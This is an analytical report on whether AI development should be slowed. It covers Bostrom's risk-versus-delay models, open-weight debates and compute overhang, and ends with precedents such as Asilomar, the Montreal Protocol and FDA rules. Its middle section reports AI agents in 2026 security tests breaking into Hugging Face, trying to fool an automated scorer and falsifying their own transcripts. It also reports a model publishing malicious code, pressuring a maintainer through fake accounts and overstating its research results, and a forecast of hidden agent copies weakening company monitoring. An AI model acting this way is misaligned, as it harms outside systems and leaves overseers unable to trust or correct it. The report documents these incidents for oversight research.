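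Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the maximum acceptable risk would be 33%.

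Most people who want a delay don't want it to last forever, so a more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% a year. With a starting risk of 5%, people should launch at once. With 20% they should wait eight months, and with 50% about nine years.

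These delays are too short even if one accepts Bostrom's values, because he assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. With 40 years left on average, that chance is 1 in 40, or about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 60 million, because most people are young and will die much later. With the real death rate of about 0.7%, the best delay for a 20% starting risk rises from eight months to almost 12 years. The 12-year figure is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but the result depends heavily on Bostrom's simplification.

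In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best plan is often to move quickly to human-level AI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could learn most during the pause because they would have the actual system to study. Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His position is closer to Amodei's than to Andreessen's.

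In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and says nothing about consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper suggests a partial reply. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and nobody has asked them to consent to a delay either.

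### How much risk a delay must remove

A simpler calculation shows how much safer a delay has to make AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, equal to 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.37 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.63%.

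This assumes that delaying AI by a year delays its benefits by a year, that the delay creates no new dangers, and that every death counts equally, however long the person would otherwise have lived. The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI would halve deaths | 0.37 |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.73 |
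| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| AI would halve deaths, but a year's delay in AI delays cures by only six months | 0.18 |
| AI would halve deaths, but each person saved gains 10 years, compared with the 40 an average person would lose in a catastrophe | 0.09 |
| AI would halve deaths, but the delay adds 0.2 points of risk from other causes, such as war | 0.57 |

Counting future generations would make every figure much smaller.

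Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should therefore accept a year's delay if it removes about a twenty-seventh of that risk. At 1%, the delay would have to remove more than a third of the risk. Anyone who puts the risk below 0.37% should oppose the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. To be worthwhile, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period would have to lower the risk by about 0.13 percentage points.

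Andreessen is probably right that slowing AI would lead to some deaths, but a delay could still save more lives than it loses if it allowed even fairly modest progress on safety. The case for delay fails if the risk is very small or researchers make no use of the time.

### What AI has achieved so far

Nobody has shown that AI can halve deaths. Its most impressive results in 2026 are in mathematics. According to Axios, OpenAI's Astra made advances on ten open problems from fields as different as group theory and lattice cryptography. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

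AI has also made software safer. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years.

In medicine, some of the best evidence comes from specialised systems. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI to screen mammograms found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. A cap on frontier models could have prevented the advances in mathematics and software, but no proposed cap would have prevented this one, because the system only reads images.

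Trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. In Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students seldom used the AI tutor. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

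The largest promised benefits of AI have not arrived yet. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg says that he and his wife set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and that he now expects this to happen much sooner. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. A typical drug that AI discovers today would therefore not reach patients until the late 2030s.

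Slow clinical trials don't necessarily make a pause less harmful. If finding a cure requires a better AI model, a year's pause delays the cure by a year, however long the trials take. The harm is smaller where laboratories already have too many promising drugs to test.

### Writing rules for systems nobody has built

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission first, an approach he calls "permissionless innovation". According to *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI regulation, governments taking this approach would deal with harms as they appeared, and would only enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself, for example through voluntary standards.

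The argument against early limits is that legislators cannot write good rules for systems they have never seen. People have used models far more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so a permanent limit at the level named in the 2023 pause letter would have prevented much useful work. Amodei thinks that detailed laws written in 2023 would have missed the real risks. Bostrom argues that companies busy with paperwork may neglect safety, and that people who see one pointless pause may refuse a later one that would have helped.

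Waiting for harm to appear works when people can survive and repair it, but not when a disaster leaves nobody able to respond. Even ordinary harms can be slow to correct. The first app that digitally undresses people appeared seven years before European legislators banned such apps.

Governments can also require companies to report serious incidents, admit outside evaluators and disclose what they are training, all without predicting what AI will become. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants governments to focus on keeping their options open so they can respond to a broad range of developments. In making this case, it assumes a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that it could do so within ten years. Thierer's objection is convincing against detailed rules about how future systems must work, but much less so against these measures,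 which would help legislators write better rules later.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society too slowly to justify drastic limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They think its effects could still be large but will take decades, because companies first have to turn models into useful products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors, and took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

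Unreliability also slows adoption. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may always succeed at the same 70%, in which case a company can safely use it for those. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan says most tests don't distinguish between the two cases. His team found that over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

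Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), but argued that society should become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could pay people to find software flaws, help hospitals and schools secure their networks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses.

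Restrictions, by contrast, depend on keeping dangerous models away from attackers. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting closed models gains little time. To gain more, governments would have to control what researchers publish and which models anyone may release. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat the restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

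Kapoor and Narayanan cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that free tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders came to rely on these tools.

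Their case for resilience is strong, but it doesn't justify rejecting every limit. Resilience takes time to build, and they concede that the US government has done little so far. They also say testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and even a few months would help a hospital that has to replace old software. Their claim about slow adoption doesn't cover accidents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them.

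A more basic limitation is that Narayanan expects AI to behave like a normal technology only "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. Supporters of pacing want limits because they fear such a discontinuity. He doubts that self-improvement would quickly lead to superintelligence, because AI is much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check. In July he also said that language models were nowhere near the great creative leaps of human scientists. The mathematical results since then make that harder to believe, although computers can check answers in mathematics.

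### Spreading power instead of concentrating it

Other opponents of limits fear the people who would control AI under them. On 24 July 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, defending open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic was absent.

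The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models would let a flaw or break-in at one company affect everyone. When anyone can download a model, more researchers can look for weaknesses, small firms can build on it cheaply, and customers can leave a supplier they dislike. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it, and that people can modify it in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. But they think defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

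Defenders of open-weight models compare them to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a programmer can read source code, find a mistake and publish a correction, but nobody can yet read a neural network's parameters in that way. An attacker who has downloaded a dangerous model also has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

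Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want different things. He would give everyone access to superintelligence, so that people could check one another as they do in a democracy. He thinks that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, and adds that defenders would have more computing power than criminals. He also wants AI companies to show the government unfinished models and lend it engineers to secure critical infrastructure.

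A balance of power works best when attack and defence are about equally easy. Two opposing lawyers can answer each other's arguments, but a second virus does not cancel the first. In its reply to the open-weights letter, Anthropic warned that capable models might quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic weapons, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Zuckerberg's plan would also leave people unequal in power, because he would offer free versions and auction extra compute. A rich litigant could then pay for an AI lawyer to spend longer on a case.

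In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Aguirre raised a more fundamental objection to Zuckerberg's argument, asking how people could control something far more capable than they are. If they can't, giving everyone a superintelligence would not give them power over anything. The argument therefore assumes that researchers will solve the control problem, which worries most supporters of limits.

The risk of concentrating power is still a good reason to choose limits carefully. An agency that licenses frontier developers would give its officials, and the companies they approved, considerable power over everyone else. A training cap that applied to all developers would favour the leading developers less, although someone would still have to inspect the data centres.

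Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Such a rule could stop many open releases even if it applied equally to all models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testers would have to judge it without them, while a closed model could pass because of its safeguards. Critics such as David Sacks suspect that large companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

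### Hardware that builds up during a pause

If governments pause the training of new models, factories can still make chips and researchers can still look for better methods. When the pause ends, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. Bostrom includes this "overhang" in a list of more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire.

Suppose that each year developers normally double the compute in their largest training run, and better methods triple what they can do with the same compute. Each year's best model then has six times the effective compute of the last, and people have a year to study it before the next one arrives. If chips and methods kept improving at that rate during a three-year pause, the first new model could have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the effective compute of the last one, and people would have had no chance to learn from the two models that would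 have come in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and governments can no longer control them.

Nobody knows how large the overhang would be, but the figure of 216 is probably too high, because some of that progress depends on the training that the pause would stop. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, though they would still need some to run existing ones. Researchers also find many of their improvements by training models.

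A regulator could prevent the jump by letting developers resume in steps. For example, it could allow each new model at most twice the effective compute of the last, and test each model before allowing the next. The adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend works similarly. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that simply expires, but a much weaker one to a pace limit.

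Even so, any limit would become harder to enforce as hardware accumulated, because more groups could break it each year. MIRI's draft treaty includes chip monitoring and research restrictions to prevent this. Those measures require the kind of intrusive control that many opponents of limits fear.

Bostrom finds it more attractive for a leading company to pause voluntarily and use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up, so the overhang cannot grow very large. But he estimates that any company's lead is only a few months. That might be enough for the first burst of safety research he expects once human-level AI exists, but not for the longer pauses that are optimal in his models when the initial risk is high.

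## Evidence on whether AI systems are escaping control

The case for slowing AI development depends partly on how well people control existing systems. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real outsiders during security tests. These incidents are the most detailed evidence so far, although they all happened in unusual conditions.

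### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires an agent to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

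Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

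Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI ran no such check.

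Hundreds of agents divided up this work, and one of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing because the results might help the others. Some also tampered with their transcripts; Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small trials.

Agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information about the scorer. They broke in on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories.

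Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after agents in another test had set off an alarm by taking over part of OpenAI's research systems.

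Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised against stopping it because they saw no need. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests three days later.

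### Motives and the limits of the investigation

Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in wider access to systems and credentials, and 21 in helping other agents.

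Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it might be unethical, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did. When agents tried to conceal what they were doing, they mostly targeted the automated scorer and other automatic checks, and there was little sign that they tried to deceive people.

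The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents.

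The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

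The scale and sequence of the attack are fairly certain, because the agents' messages and the two companies' records support them. The evidence for the motives is weaker, because it comes from one model's classification of what other models wrote while working, and a model does not always write down what drives its behaviour.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. AISI reported its own incident on 4 August.

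| Tester | Internet access | Scale | Most serious act | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supposed to be blocked | About 700 agents in a joint attack | Broke into Hugging Face | Traced from an alarm in another test, nine days after the break-in |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake, though the models had been told it was off | Seven runs, with one agent in each | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Later searches of stored transcripts |
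| AISI | Deliberately on | 10 of 122 runs | Sent malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it | Security alarm on 28 July, with containment within an hour |

Claude Mythos 5 committed the worst act in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. It took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

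Anthropic has changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet they could reach was a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from various points in the transcript. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped during the original incident after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns.

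UK AISI replayed its own incident in a simulation (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other developers.

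The model was right that the replay was a simulation, but a model that reaches this conclusion for bad reasons can also reach it when the target is real, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count such attacks as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

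### Training models to please the grader

The agents in the security tests were trying to get a good result, so it matters whether training makes models aim for a high score rather than what people want. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour in training, so they are hard to tell apart. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which describes an experiment that separates the two aims.

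Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. For example, if a model learns that graders like long answers and users like short ones, the length of its answers shows whose preference it follows. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones.

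The experiment covers a single run of an older model, without the safety training that developers normally add. The researchers also had to teach the models what each party wanted, and models may respond differently to preferences they learn about in ordinary training. Siding with a grader also doesn't mean that a model would harm someone for a better score.

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides more direct evidence. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use, and some earned rewards by doing so. One agent, asked to recreate a program it was not supposed to see, found the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded an agent for breaking out of its task, weeks or months before the attack. More encouragingly, Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not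 increase over its training runs, and that more alignment training reduced it.

### A warning shot or a badly designed test

After the investigation, Ajeya Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one people will get. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a lone agent altering a test so that it would pass. This time, more than a thousand agents pursued projects that outlasted individual agents and worked on ways to falsify their own records. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to keep unauthorised copies running secretly inside an AI company. She expects frontier agents to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027. The hidden agents might then weaken the company's monitoring and influence the training of its next models. Her forecast, like Amodei's for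 roughly the same period, is an extrapolation.

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario", caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. According to Fortune, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise found no goal beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. Earlier, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed case, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

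The evidence suggests that the agents were not seeking power or survival for themselves. They ended their own runs to help others pass a test, and some of those that Hugging Face locked out simply waited or reported that their access had expired.

Barten and Yampolskiy's argument that capable systems will gather resources and resist control does not depend on those systems wanting power. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample of 100 sought wider access or credentials, though their final goal was only to pass a hacking test. The incident also looks less like an outlier because, according to The Record, agents in separate sessions at AISI found one another, shared credentials and left instructions for agents that arrived later.

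People could still shut the agents down once they knew what was happening, so none of these incidents was a full loss of control. Like Wiener's overseer, OpenAI had a working off switch but did not know it was time to use it. The incidents are much stronger evidence that supervision is falling behind than that AI systems are resisting correction. AISI contained its incident within an hour, which suggests that better monitoring can fix part of the problem.

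### Ordinary use and newer models

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Codex can also use a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI found this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts OpenAI tested.

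This is good evidence that safeguards help, but it comes from the company whose safeguards failed to cover the original test. Even a low rate can cause many incidents over enough runs. If agents attacked something in 1% of research runs and 0.01% of product runs, ten million product runs would still produce 1,000 attacks. The true number is probably far lower, because most customers' tasks give an agent no reason to hack anything. The greater danger is inside AI companies, which run their most capable models before anyone else does, often without the safeguards they put on products.

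Monitoring has weaknesses too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well.

Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

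The 30% figure could be wrong in either direction. If newer models hold back because they recognise a test, they may attack more often in real use. But they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they may attack less often when the targets are plainly real.

### How much AI research AI does

The time left to improve supervision depends on how fast models become more capable, which depends on how much of the research they do themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's report on an Anthropic securities filing.

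The 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is a rough guide at best. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is only 1.35 times for a 26% share. METR's figure of 1.97 is higher, presumably because AI also speeds up work that people lead. At a 90% share, the formula would give a tenfold speed-up, so automating the last parts of the work would speed up research the most.

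Inventing new methods may be one of those last parts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

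AI therefore does much of the work of building new models, but in this test it fell well short of human researchers at inventing better ways to train them. This is a reason to doubt that full recursive self-improvement has begun. It is weaker evidence that there will be years of warning, because the test covered a single method and Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. The overstated write-ups also make supervision harder, because developers rely more on AI's own account of the results as it does more of the research.

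### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the rate of serious violations in ordinary work, including work inside AI companies. Outside evaluators could search a random sample of real transcripts and publish the number of violations per million runs. If that rate fell as models became more capable, it would support the view that engineers can fix these faults as they go. If it rose despite better safeguards, developers would be losing control of their systems.

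Evaluators could also compare models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in similar real tasks. If newer models behaved equally well in both, better training would probably explain their improvement. If they behaved worse in real tasks, the test results would be falsely reassuring.

Resistance would look different from anything in the 2026 incidents. An agent might hide copies of itself from its developer to keep running, or deliberately restore its own access after people had removed it. A single well-documented case outside a staged test would be strong evidence for Cotra's reading. The absence of such cases would count against it only if developers could show that they would have noticed one. They could test this with drills in which a trusted team secretly runs harmless but unauthorised agents and measures how long it takes anyone to stop them.

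Epoch AI could estimate how much time remains by repeating its experiment with several unpublished methods. If models regularly matched the human results and reported their own results accurately, this would remove one of the best reasons to think that AI research still depends on people.

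## What early limits cost and achieved in other technologies

Limits on AI could give developers time to improve supervision, but opponents expect them to stifle progress. Limits on other technologies provide some evidence. A pause in genetic experiments and bans on blinding lasers and ozone-destroying chemicals seem to have caused fairly small losses. Economists have found much larger losses from American drug approval, Germany's nuclear phase-out and European data protection law.

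### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. One team put frog genes into bacteria. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), that experiment raised fears that cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes could escape from a laboratory, but it also encouraged entrepreneurs.

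In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the voluntary moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

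About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most of them agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict guidelines, ending a general pause of seven months, but they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal rules in 1976 and began to relax them substantially within three years, after tests suggested that the hazards were smaller than feared. In one test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

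The field flourished. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, opened in 1976. Its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria two years later, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. The rules did slow some researchers down. A Harvard team also trying to make human insulin had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech's team avoided that because it used synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover.

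Nobody has measured the total harm done by the pause, and it may have had no benefit. No one has traced an outbreak of disease to a recombinant organism, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the signatories could not have known at the time how the risks would turn out, and they postponed some experiments for only a few months to find out more. A better criticism is that the Asilomar meeting succeeded partly because its organisers left the hardest subjects, biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, off the agenda.

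### Blinding lasers and the ozone layer

By 1995, the United States and China had developed portable lasers that could permanently damage soldiers' eyes from far away. That October, governments adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled its most advanced programme the same month. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol, and no army has used such weapons widely.

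The protocol on blinding lasers did not require armies to give up much. They may still use lasers to guide bombs and measure distances, even if the lasers sometimes blind people by accident. They also have many other ways to disable an enemy. The protocol has no inspections and does not forbid production. Blinding lasers might therefore have remained rare without it, although the American programme shows that at least one army wanted them.

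In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not yet established its cause when governments made the agreement. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the limit to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

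Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances covered by the Montreal Protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency compared projected ozone levels with and without the treaty, and estimated that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate depends on what countries would have done without the treaty. Some would probably have cut production anyway, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

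The Montreal Protocol is a weak precedent for acting early, because companies had sold CFCs for more than fifty years before the agreement. Substitutes also made limiting CFCs unusually easy. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support worldwide limits when it expected to sell the replacements. Some of these replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to restrict them too.

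### American drug approval

Before 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. A 1962 law also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the deadline. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of drugs with new chemical formulas fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

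To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and the number of existing drugs. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the entire decline to the law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones, and estimated a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

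Fifteen years of data is not much for a model of this kind. As a check, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but 48% fewer in 1966–71, which supports his conclusion that the law had a large effect. However, later comparisons found that British companies were also getting fewer new drugs for their research spending, though the fall was less steep. So some of the American decline probably had other causes, such as companies having already found the easier drugs.

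More seriously, the 5–10% figure leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman discussed in a longer study. British patients could take the heart drug practolol from 1970, but it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew the tablets a few years later. The FDA never approved practolol, so in Peltzman's count of new drugs it would be one that Americans missed.

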